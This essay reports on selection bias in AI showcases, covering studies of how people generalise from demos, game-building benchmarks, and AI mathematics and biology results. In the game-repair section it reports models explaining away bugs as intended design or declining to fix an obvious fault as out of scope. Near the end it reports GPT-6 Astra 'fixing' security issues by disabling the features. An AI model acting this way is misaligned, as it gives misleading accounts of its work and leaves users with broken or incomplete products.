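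One of Brooks's examples is a 2015 program that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that also knows roughly how a baby's body is put together and where the baby is in the picture. The program lacked both kinds of information. It could have labelled a jumbled collage of baby parts "baby", and it would have been useless for showing a robot where to hold a bottle to feed the baby.

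In a passage from *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017) that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks points out that we watch someone do one job and judge from it how well they would do others. This works for people because human abilities tend to occur together in familiar combinations, but it can fail for a machine that learned the task in another way.

Some of Brooks's examples are out of date. When Claude Fable 5 corrected its raccoon game from screenshots, it needed much of the spatial understanding that the 2015 program lacked. Brooks's forecast also looks much too pessimistic now. He thought people were grossly overestimating what machines would be able to do in the next few decades. But his distinction doesn't depend on that forecast, because someone who has seen a model perform a single task still has to guess what else it can do, however capable models become.

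In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make that guess. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

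For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, didn't affect what they expected on arithmetic. This is mildly reassuring about demos, because it suggests that people who enjoy a raccoon game won't automatically trust the same model with their taxes. Failures also seemed to influence people more than successes did. A program trained on the survey answers predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

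When people did generalise, they were sometimes wrong because a model's success at one task didn't predict success at related tasks as well as a person's would. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, correctly tracked which positions football players held after a series of swaps, but got a nearly identical puzzle wrong. People who had seen the correct answer had become more confident that the model would solve the other puzzle.

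Vafa and colleagues give an example of how this can make a more capable model worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the second model may reasonably assume that it can do single-variable calculus, which is easier, and rely on it for questions it gets wrong. Users of the arithmetic model are less likely to make that mistake.

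The researchers also looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored each one from 0 to 1 by how well its answers matched people's expectations. For a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, GPT-4 was the best of the eight, with 0.569. For a cautious user who wanted 99% confidence, it was the worst, with 0.379. But the best model at 99% scored only slightly higher, at 0.392, and the researchers used their trained program to estimate people's expectations instead of asking about every pair. The reversal is therefore not strong evidence that better models are more misleading.

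People judge what AI can do partly by how difficult a task is. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect AI to struggle with the same problems that humans find hard. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%, but a problem's difficulty for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it.

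Another 911 participants then predicted ChatGPT's answers, and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. The first group expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as for a human. They also raised their expectations more after ChatGPT solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. That would be sensible if they were judging a person, because someone who can solve hard problems can nearly always solve easy ones.

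Most people couldn't make a 3D shooter, and those who can would need weeks or months. A viewer who judges AI by human standards therefore sees a working shooter as evidence of great general ability. The same viewer learns little from a correctly completed form, because filling in forms seems easy, even if that is what the viewer needs help with.

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave people plenty of evidence, and many still overgeneralised. People got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each set right, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to a human and the hard ones to the AI. Participants made 60 choices, learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded, and then chose a final policy.

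When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of the participants in the end gave it both sets, including the one where humans were better. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", only 15% did. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, but the result suggests that presenting an AI as human-like encourages people to assume its abilities go together as a person's do.

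The same habit leads people to read too much into silly failures. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents some useless answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some of the mistakes were understandable, such as telling someone who asks which car seat to buy where to install one. Others were bizarre, such as answering the same question with advice about baby food. When later offered a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles, 49% of those who saw the understandable kind chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre kind. Yet other parents had rated both kinds as equally unhelpful, and most of the chatbot's answers were good. A post that mocks a model for miscounting the letters in "strawberry" can therefore mislead people about its other abilities, just as an impressive game can.

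A later laboratory experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), found a related tendency called self-projection, in which people base their expectations of an AI on themselves.

The AI systems in the 2024 experiments are far weaker than those of late 2026. A current model would get nearly all of the school mathematics problems right, so people would have little left to misjudge on that test. The habit of judging AI by human standards probably changes more slowly than the models do, but Vafa and colleagues note that it may change as people get used to AI.

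### The case nobody tested

Participants in these experiments judged numbers, fund advertisements, exam questions and parenting advice, not viral demos. No one played a game that an AI had made and then estimated how the model would do on the next prompt, or on a different kind of task such as a tax return. The studies of selection neglect did not involve AI, and participants in the studies of AI mostly judged single answers that nobody had picked to impress an audience. The two mistakes probably add up when a picked success is also on an unusual kind of task, but this is a guess.

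The experiments also don't show how many attempts people imagine when they see a post. Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show them, and many still ignored the selection. Viewers of a demo have to guess how the poster chose, which ought to be harder. But people who use social media every day know that others post their best holiday photographs, and some may suspect cherry-picking even when there was none.

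Vafa and colleagues showed people one answer before asking them to update their beliefs, but a feed can contain dozens of games in a week. Someone who treats these as independent successes will become far too confident if many of the posters used the same prompting method, as happened in August 2026.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether viewers correct for selection. Researchers could show everyone the same working game, telling one group that it came from a single attempt announced in advance, a second group that it was the best of 50 attempts, and a third group nothing about how it was chosen. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the model's next game works. If the third group's estimates match the first group's, the third group is not correcting for selection.

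## How do AI-built games score when every attempt counts, and do they predict other work?

At least four groups of researchers built benchmarks in 2026 that score every game a model makes, including the broken and dull ones. The leading models could usually produce a game that ran. They lost points mainly because the games had too little content, looked unfinished, or got worse after the opening. A model's rank at making games roughly predicts its rank at related work, such as repairing software, but there is much less evidence about office work.

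### Building a game from a description

Luo, Wang and colleagues (*GameCraft-Bench*, 2026) gave seven AI systems descriptions of 140 small 2D games, from platformers to visual novels, to build in the game engine Godot. The systems also had to submit recordings of key presses and mouse clicks that would show each game in action. The researchers' software launched each game, replayed the inputs and filmed the result. An AI judge then scored frames from the video against a checklist the systems had never seen. A game that didn't launch, or came without a usable recording, scored zero.

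So the benchmark includes a kind of demonstration, because the system chooses which parts of the game the judge will see. It can't drop a game that went badly.

The best system, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 41.46% of the points in this June 2026 test, and GPT-5.5 came second with 39.49%. Opus 4.7 got 55% of the points for basic mechanics but 37% for art and presentation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 2.15% overall, largely because it often failed to submit usable recordings, so its score is a poor measure of its games' quality.

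A score of 41% is an average of partial marks, not the share of games that worked, and only games good enough to publish get full marks on the checklists. The score therefore can't be used as the success rate when calculating the chance that repeated tries will produce a working game.

The AI judge gave almost the same scores when it marked the same videos ten times. On a small sample of games by Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, it scored slightly higher than human markers, averaging 26.0% to their 22.7%. Luo and colleagues point out that none of this measures whether a game is fun.

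The building test in *GameXpert-Bench*, an August 2026 benchmark, is closer to the demonstrations that people post online. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same 97 requests for browser games, 44 of them in 3D. For each game, the model started with an empty folder and got a single prompt. Claude Opus 5, the model behind that summer's wave of games, came first with 79.7 out of 100. Claude Fable 5 scored 75.8 and Kimi K3 71.3.

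People determined half of each score by rating how the games looked and how they felt to play. An AI agent determined the other half by reading the code, playing the game and working through a checklist. The researchers wrote the checklist by pooling everything that happened in all the models' games for the same request and sorting it into core features and extras. A model therefore gets a high mark if its game does most of what its rivals' games do, which is an easier standard than being good enough to publish.

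Three models took both tests, and their scores suggest that results depend heavily on the standard used. Opus 4.7 scored 41 on GameCraft-Bench and 62 on the building part of GameXpert-Bench, and GPT-5.5 scored 39 and 59. GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, scored 18 and 58. The higher scores don't show that models had nearly mastered games by August.

The typical weakness was thin content. The 15 models averaged 77.5 for core features and 46.1 for extras, and every model scored lower on extras. Text or buttons overlapped or ran off the screen in about 15% of the games. In about 5% of the checks, a feature existed in the code but failed or only partly worked in play, most often because the game crashed or didn't load. Such failures occurred in 0.9% of the checks for Opus 5 and 17.3% for the weakest model, Seed-2.1-pro.

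The 3D games scored 5.8 points lower than the 2D ones. Their scores were 8.8 points lower on core features but only 2.4 points lower on visual quality, so anyone judging the 3D games by their looks would miss most of what was wrong.

### Repairing and improving games

Chen and colleagues also tested how well models repair games. They put between 19 and 27 bugs into each of 50 working game levels. In one version of the task, the model got a complete list of the bugs. In the other, it was told only about matters of taste, such as odd colours, and had to find the serious faults itself. A bug counted as fixed only if the repair didn't break anything else.

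When given the full list of bugs, the models all did quite well, and only about 13 points separated the best from the worst. The gap grew to about 38 points when they had to find the bugs themselves. The main score is roughly the percentage of tasks on which a model fixed nearly every bug, and Opus 5 led with 39.0.

Some models found faults but didn't fix them. Claude Opus 4.8 explained away some of the planted bugs as deliberate design. GLM-5.2 noticed that a game's enemies weren't working at all, but decided that fixing them went beyond the small changes it had been asked to make. Someone who posts a generated game after a minute of play may have a similar problem, because neither the model nor the player has identified what is broken.

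In the improvement test, each model received 17 playable games and six requests per game, covering areas such as difficulty, artwork and sound. It had to carry out the requests in order, building on its own earlier changes. Opus 5 led again with 93.96, on a scale that gives no weight to requests that every model fulfilled or every model failed. The models were weakest at designing levels and balancing the numbers that control a game's difficulty. A small error could also break a whole game, as when MiniMax-M3 wrote the requested arcade-style design but left out a closing tag, and the browser showed a blank page.

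When the researchers ran the whole improvement test three times, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score varied by only 0.13 points between runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's varied by 36. Each overall score is an average over all 17 games, so the results for any one game may have varied even more. A single impressive result from Gemini 3.5 Flash would have been a poor guide to what the next user would get.

### Rebuilding a game after playing it

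A model that builds a game from a description can choose any details the description leaves out. Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) removed most of that freedom in *GameRecreationBench* by asking AI systems to copy 100 existing games, 48 of them in 3D. Each system could play the original through the screen, keyboard and mouse, but couldn't see its code, and then had to rebuild it in the Godot game engine. An AI judge compared videos of the copy and the original, using about a hundred criteria for each game.

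GPT-6 Astra scored highest in this autumn 2026 test, with 55.12 out of 100 at about $31 a game. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.67 at $41 a game, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 51.83 at $18. Even Astra reached 75 points on fewer than one game in five. A second AI judge marked a sample of the copies and gave every system about six points more, but the ranking stayed the same.

The copies were much better at the start than later on. Astra earned 69.9% of the points for what a player meets right after launch and 45.7% for everything beyond that. Most of the lost points were for things missing from the copies, such as later levels, other modes and proper endings.

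The cause was mostly that the systems explored too little of the original games. The four leading systems rebuilt about 90% of the gameplay they did come across. Depending on the system, the longest continuous session with the original typically lasted between 21 and 144 seconds. In 691 of the 700 runs, the agent itself decided the copy was finished.

Visitors who try an AI-made game for half a minute are therefore likely to see its best part. The drop may be smaller for games made from a prompt, where the model has no original to explore, but the thin content in GameXpert-Bench suggests that it occurs in those games too.

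Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-6.1 Sol in different harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and run code. It scored 46.24 in OpenAI's Codex and 51.53 in Anthropic's Claude Code. That difference is twice the gap between Astra and Opus 5.5, which also ran in different harnesses, so their scores don't show which model is better at copying games.

### Large 3D games and players' votes

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of project that Claude of Duty made famous. It used 108 detailed specifications, each for one part of a popular commercial game, such as a single boss fight or racing circuit. Starting from an empty folder, an agent had to plan, write and test a browser game, and find or generate the 3D models for it. A typical game took several hours and about 700 to 1,100 tool calls. The longest run used 2.13 billion tokens, but most of the tokens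 in such totals come from rereading, because the agents went over the same text 39 to 49 times on average.

The researchers used automated tests to check whether the code followed the rules in the specification, for example whether a kart used up one boost at a time. AI playtesters rated how clear the 3D scenes were and how well the games responded. People also played two games made from the same specification, without knowing which model had made which, and voted for the better one. The last column of the table estimates how often each model would win such a vote against an average opponent.

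| Model | Code tests | 3D presentation | Playability | Players' votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

Astra and Kimi K3 nearly tied on the code tests, but players strongly preferred Astra's games. The AI playtesters noticed that Kimi K3's games looked worse but rated them well above GLM-5.3's, and the players disagreed. Bai and colleagues suggest that the ratings differed because the AI playtesters saw short, silent clips, while people played a whole session.

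The work logs show a difference in testing that may explain the players' preference. About 90% of the two OpenAI models' checks involved building and running the complete game. For Kimi K3, 63.5% of checks were tests of separate pieces of code. Those tests can all pass even if the game never appears on a screen. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only four systems, each in its own harness.

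In 86% of the games, the AI playtesters rated menus and instructions higher than controls. Bai and colleagues think models learned to make menus from ordinary web pages, whereas good controls need the camera, the input and the reaction to a hit to work together in real time.

The next table lists the best scores. None of these tests included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, so the current best scores are probably higher. In the building part of GameXpert-Bench, Anthropic's models gained almost 18 points in the two steps from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.

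| Test | Date | Best model tested | Score | What earns points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GameCraft-Bench | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.5 | Publishable quality in replayed clips |
| GameXpert-Bench, building | August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 79.7 | Features seen in the models' games, and human ratings |
| GameXpert-Bench, repairing | August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 39.0 | Fixing nearly every bug in a game |
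| GameXpert-Bench, improving | August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 94.0 | Fulfilling requests, mainly the hard ones |
| GameRecreationBench | Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 55.1 | Matching the original game |
| 3D GameDev Arena, code tests | Autumn 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | Following the rules in the specification |

### One person's sense of fun

In October 2026, Willison judged that Claude Opus 5.5 could make fun games. Willison had told it to make a game about battling drones "a LOT more fun", and it did. Several people Willison met at a technology gathering that month had similar experiences.

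The benchmarks mostly don't measure fun. Luo and colleagues leave it out, and Lu and colleagues measure whether a copy matches its original, which may itself be boring. The players' votes in 3D GameDev Arena come closest to measuring fun, but the arena included no Claude models, so the votes can't be used to test Willison's view that Opus 5.5 has a better sense of fun than Astra.

The human ratings in GameXpert-Bench do fit Willison's timing. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the score for extra content rose by 22.4 points and the score for visual quality by 6.4, but the score for the experience of playing rose by only 0.4. So the August games had more content and looked better than earlier ones, but weren't much better to play. Willison thought roughly the same in August, two months before Opus 5.5 changed his mind.

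But Willison chose the prompts and knew which model had made each game, and the post doesn't give the number of dull games. Willison is an expert on language models but admits to not knowing much about game design. A blind vote between Opus 5.5 and Astra on the same hundred ideas would be much stronger evidence about which is better at making fun games. But it would take months to organise, and both models might be out of date by then.

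### The pelican on a bicycle

Willison's older test is even simpler. The whole prompt is "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". The model has to write code that places the wheels, frame, wings and feet, and in the basic version it does this without seeing the result.

The pelican test began as a joke about how hard it is to compare models. In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, Willison (2026) recalls that for the first year the quality of the pelicans matched that of the models surprisingly well. By July 2026 that connection was "mostly severed". The Chinese model GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although Willison didn't consider it nearly as capable as Fable 5.

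The main reason Willison gives for not comparing models this way is that drawing the pelican doesn't involve tools. Much of a current model's value depends on whether it can keep using tools reliably through a long task, which a single drawing can't test.

Within one family of models, the quality of the pelicans still tracks general ability fairly well. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, Neon scores 61, and the cheaper Hydrogen scores 54. Willison found that Hydrogen also drew the worst pelicans, but Carbon drew the best, even though Neon scores one point higher on the index.

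The result also depends on how long the model thinks. At its "high" setting, Hydrogen drew a plain pelican that cost 4 cents. At the next setting up, it drew one about as good as Neon's, for 24 cents. Depending on which of Hydrogen's pictures someone posted, it could look like a weak model or a strong one. More thinking doesn't always help, though. Claude Fable 5.2 drew a good pelican at its second-highest setting, but at the highest it used up its limit of 128,000 tokens on thinking and returned no picture.

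### Could labs train for the pelican?

The test is now famous enough that AI companies might want to do well on it. OpenAI included a pelican on a bicycle in a video about GPT-6 Astra, and Google promoted Gemini 4 Carbon with a game in which a pelican cycles around the company's campus. A company could train its model to make this one drawing, and the result would then not be evidence of the model's other abilities.

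Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a company that did this would get caught. If a model drew a superb pelican on a bicycle, Willison would ask it for other animals on other vehicles, and much worse results would reveal the training. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, denied that the company worked on improving its models' SVG art.

Castillo (2026) carried out that check properly in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, combining eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts. Each prompt went three times to seven models from different companies, and an AI judge scored all 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well they went together.

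Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. A pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. This low rank doesn't rule out that companies gave it special attention, because it may simply be hard to draw. Castillo therefore used a statistical model to adjust for the difficulty of each combination, and looked for companies whose models did unusually well on the pelican and bicycle. GLM-5.2 had the largest boost, 0.35 points, which was small enough to be due to chance.

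The models drew most animals on bicycles facing right, and 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters faced right too. This makes it less suspicious that all 21 pelicans on bicycles did.

Willison (2026) praised the study as far more careful than earlier occasional spot checks, but it would probably have missed a boost of less than about 0.6 points. It also couldn't detect whether a company had trained its model to draw better SVG pictures of every kind, since all 48 combinations would improve together. Willison reports that Google's staff have worked on SVG specifically. This wouldn't be cheating, because people do want good SVG pictures. But it could improve a model's pelicans without improving its other work, which may partly explain why the old connection between the two no longer holds.

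As models have improved, Willison has moved on to a harder toy. His new prompt asks for a 3D animation, using real map data, in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon at turning the city into a robot.

### From games to other work

GameXpert-Bench tested the same 15 models on building, repairing and improving games, so its results can help show whether models that are good at making games are also good at something closer to ordinary software work. The rankings for building and repairing have a correlation of about 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation for building and improving is about 0.87.

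A model that builds good games is usually good at fixing them, with some large exceptions. Kimi K3 came third at building but eighth at repairing, while GPT-5.5 came twelfth at building and sixth at repairing. All of these tasks involve game code, so the link with work unrelated to games is probably weaker.

The models' scores on a general measure of ability are similar, though not in the same order. Willison reported in October 2026 that Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53, and the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored about 15 points less. In GameRecreationBench, the three stronger models scored between 52 and 55, and DeepSeek's scored 26. DeepSeek's model was well behind on both, but Astra beat Opus 5.5 at copying games and scored lower on the index. A game can therefore help a viewer tell a strong model from a weak one, but not choose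 between two strong ones.

How well Kimi K3's games predicted its office work depended on how the games were judged. The model came second to Claude Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis's private test of long knowledge-work tasks, according to a result Willison quoted in July 2026. Among the models available at that time, it also came second to Fable 5 at building games in GameXpert-Bench. But it came last in the players' votes in 3D GameDev Arena, where it faced different rivals. Someone who judged Kimi K3 by whether people enjoyed its large 3D games would probably have underestimated it as an office assistant.

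Companies also publish scores for office tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of completing tasks in ordinary computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. None of the four game benchmarks tested both models, so they can't show whether Astra improved by a similar amount at building games. For a buyer who wants help with forms and customer records, the OSWorld score is better evidence than any game, although it comes from the company selling the model.

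Real work isn't always a good way to compare models either. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) describes two days of serious programming with a preview of Opus 4.5, which did most of the work on changes to 39 files. When the preview expired, Willison went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. The work wasn't hard enough to reveal a difference between the models. Willison suggested that companies publish prompts that failed on their previous model and succeed on the new one.

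Long projects can reveal faults that short jobs and finished games would not. Willison (2026) describes a developer called Jacob, whose team let AI agents work with unusual independence. Fable 5 was the first model good enough for this, while Opus 5.5, Willison's favorite for fun games, wasn't quite good enough. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra to make the fixes from a security review, everything stopped working because Astra had secured the insecure features throughout the product by turning them off.

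## Are showcases of scientific and professional work selected too?

Yes, but a scientific result can be valuable no matter how many attempts failed before it. If a computer has checked every step of a proof, the proof is correct whether the AI solves one problem in two or one in a thousand. Someone who wants to know whether the same AI could solve their own problem still needs to know how many attempts were made, as with a browser game.

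AI companies used science heavily in their advertising in the autumn of 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model had resolved or made "substantial progress" on decades-old problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google had also announced mathematical advances. Anthropic had already promoted Claude Opus 5 to scientists in July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026).

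### Ten solutions out of how many?

OpenAI first showed Astra's mathematical abilities in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents new results by an internal version of the model on ten problems. People worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000.

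Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had paid to try without solving them. OpenAI's Noam Brown did mention failed attempts at the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous mathematics problems. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour from a mathematician's blog that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, a success rate of 2%.

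If the rumour is right, the $2,000 understates what such results cost. It comes to $200 per solution, but if each of the 490 failures cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. The failures may well have cost more each, since a model can stop when it finds a proof but otherwise may continue until its budget runs out.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that this time OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

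A reader can calculate a success rate from these figures, but the rate depends on what counts as success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and has solutions to special cases of another 27%.

| What counts as success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any solution or progress | 372 | 9% |
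| At least a special case solved | about 335 | 8% |
| Problem fully solved | about 234 | 6% |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost between $100 and $1,000. But an average over results leaves out the 3,600 or so problems on which the model made no progress. If those also took three hours each, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing, costing between $1,100 and $11,000, for each problem on which the model made progress. Even $11,000 is much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

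Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn those three papers and repaired 14 more, together about 2% of the total. That is a minimum, because mathematicians had had only four days to read the manuscripts. Such errors are much less of a worry for the 42% of results that came with a complete Lean proof.

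The withdrawals also show that some of the 722 papers depend on others, so they can't be counted as 722 separate successes. One of the most important results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other papers in the same release, so an error in either could invalidate the proof.

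The statistics don't cover the result that astonished people most, which concerns the zeta function. The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter lie on one line, where a coordinate called the real part equals 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a narrowing sliver near 1. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

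OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. Someone who reads about the zeta function, the single prompts and the three hours in one news report could easily assume they all describe the same work.

OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, readers can't check whether the prompt contained a useful hint.

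### Who chose the problems?

OpenAI stated how many problems it tried, which removed much of the distortion from publishing only successes. But readers can't tell from the total how OpenAI chose the problems, and the success rate depends on that choice. If the model nearly always solved one kind of problem and never solved any other, a list with 400 problems of the first kind and 3,600 others would also give a success rate of about 9%. That average would badly mislead a mathematician with a problem of either kind.

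Leech and colleagues call the rate "insanely impressive" but note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The new list may have been harder, or OpenAI may have used less computing on each problem, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

Open problems that mathematicians have already written down suit AI models particularly well. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) jokingly advises readers to find a nice open problem that a respected mathematician has publicised, paste it into Claude or GPT-6 Astra with some encouragement, and wait an hour or two. Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, contrasts this with ordinary research, where people spend many hours working through examples and finding the right definitions. Somebody has already done much of that work by the time a problem appears on a list of open problems.

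Many of the early successes came from an even narrower source, the problems posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that answers to these problems had been AI's greatest mathematical successes.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on a fixed set of these problems. Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult ones from the 652 still open on a website devoted to them. The models then tried all 68 without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the others solved none.

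Astra's 3% is much less impressive than the ten advances OpenAI had announced from an internal version of the same model. But selection also affected this test, making the models look worse. AI systems had already solved some Erdős problems by August, so the ones still open were probably harder for AI than the original collection. Bloom then chose difficult problems from those.

Mathematicians can also write the test themselves, as they did for First Proof, using ten research-level problems they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. After a second round, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers of four AI systems. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that seven of the ten problems got a passing grade "across four AI systems". This figure appears to combine the systems' successes,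 so any single system may have passed fewer than seven.

### A list that no company chose

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, started from the problems instead of the announcements. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 mathematicians or AI systems have resolved. In early December, the answer was 32 in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

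AI companies can't improve this result by choosing which successes to announce, because a problem they all fail at and keep quiet about still counts as one of the 100. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from August 2026, applies a similar idea to older lists, such as the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900. The note called this a crude measure and concluded that mathematics had probably sped up by then, but that it was hard to say by how much.

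The 32% is not any model's success rate, though, because it doesn't account for the number of attempts, and several companies may have tried each problem many times. It is good evidence that mathematics has changed dramatically, but a poor guide to whether one model will solve a problem that one person gives it. Companies also have the most to gain from solving famous problems, so they may have spent far more on these 100 than they would on an obscure one.

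Some mathematicians suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that prove a general claim false. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. They made up a similar share of OpenAI's release, 21%, so OpenAI's choice of problems doesn't seem to have distorted the proportion of counterexamples.

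### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with internal Claude models. djbinder describes the hypothesis as arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

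The computer has checked the steps in the 17 million lines, so to be sure of the result, people only need to confirm that the final statement is the one they care about. Such statements can be very short. Leech and colleagues counted nine lines for OpenAI's October result on the same function. Those lines used the standard Lean definition of the zeta function and left little room for trickery.

Checking a proof in Lean can't determine how much of the work was Claude's, because a Lean file doesn't record who thought of each step. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that an expert's guidance mattered for much of the work. A company using the same model without such an expert might get much less out of it.

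The check also doesn't show how often such efforts fail. By August, OpenAI had tried the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, without success. A full record would have to include attempts like those and any other famous problems that Anthropic's staff tried and gave up on.

Even without that record, luck is a poor explanation for the proof. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of proving the hypothesis on each attempt, it would need nearly 700,000 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once, and each attempt at a proof this long would be very expensive. The proof is therefore strong evidence that Claude and Alpöge together had the ability to solve such a problem, but weaker evidence about Claude alone.

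### Who found the enzyme system?

Even a model that works without guidance builds on what people have already done. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, recognised a favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. Sauer was stunned, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Mathematicians constantly reuse one another's published methods, so the reuse doesn't diminish the proofs, but some of the credit belongs to Sauer, Braun and Alpert.

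Credit is harder to settle when the earlier work is unpublished. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. But in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), CNN quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

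Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

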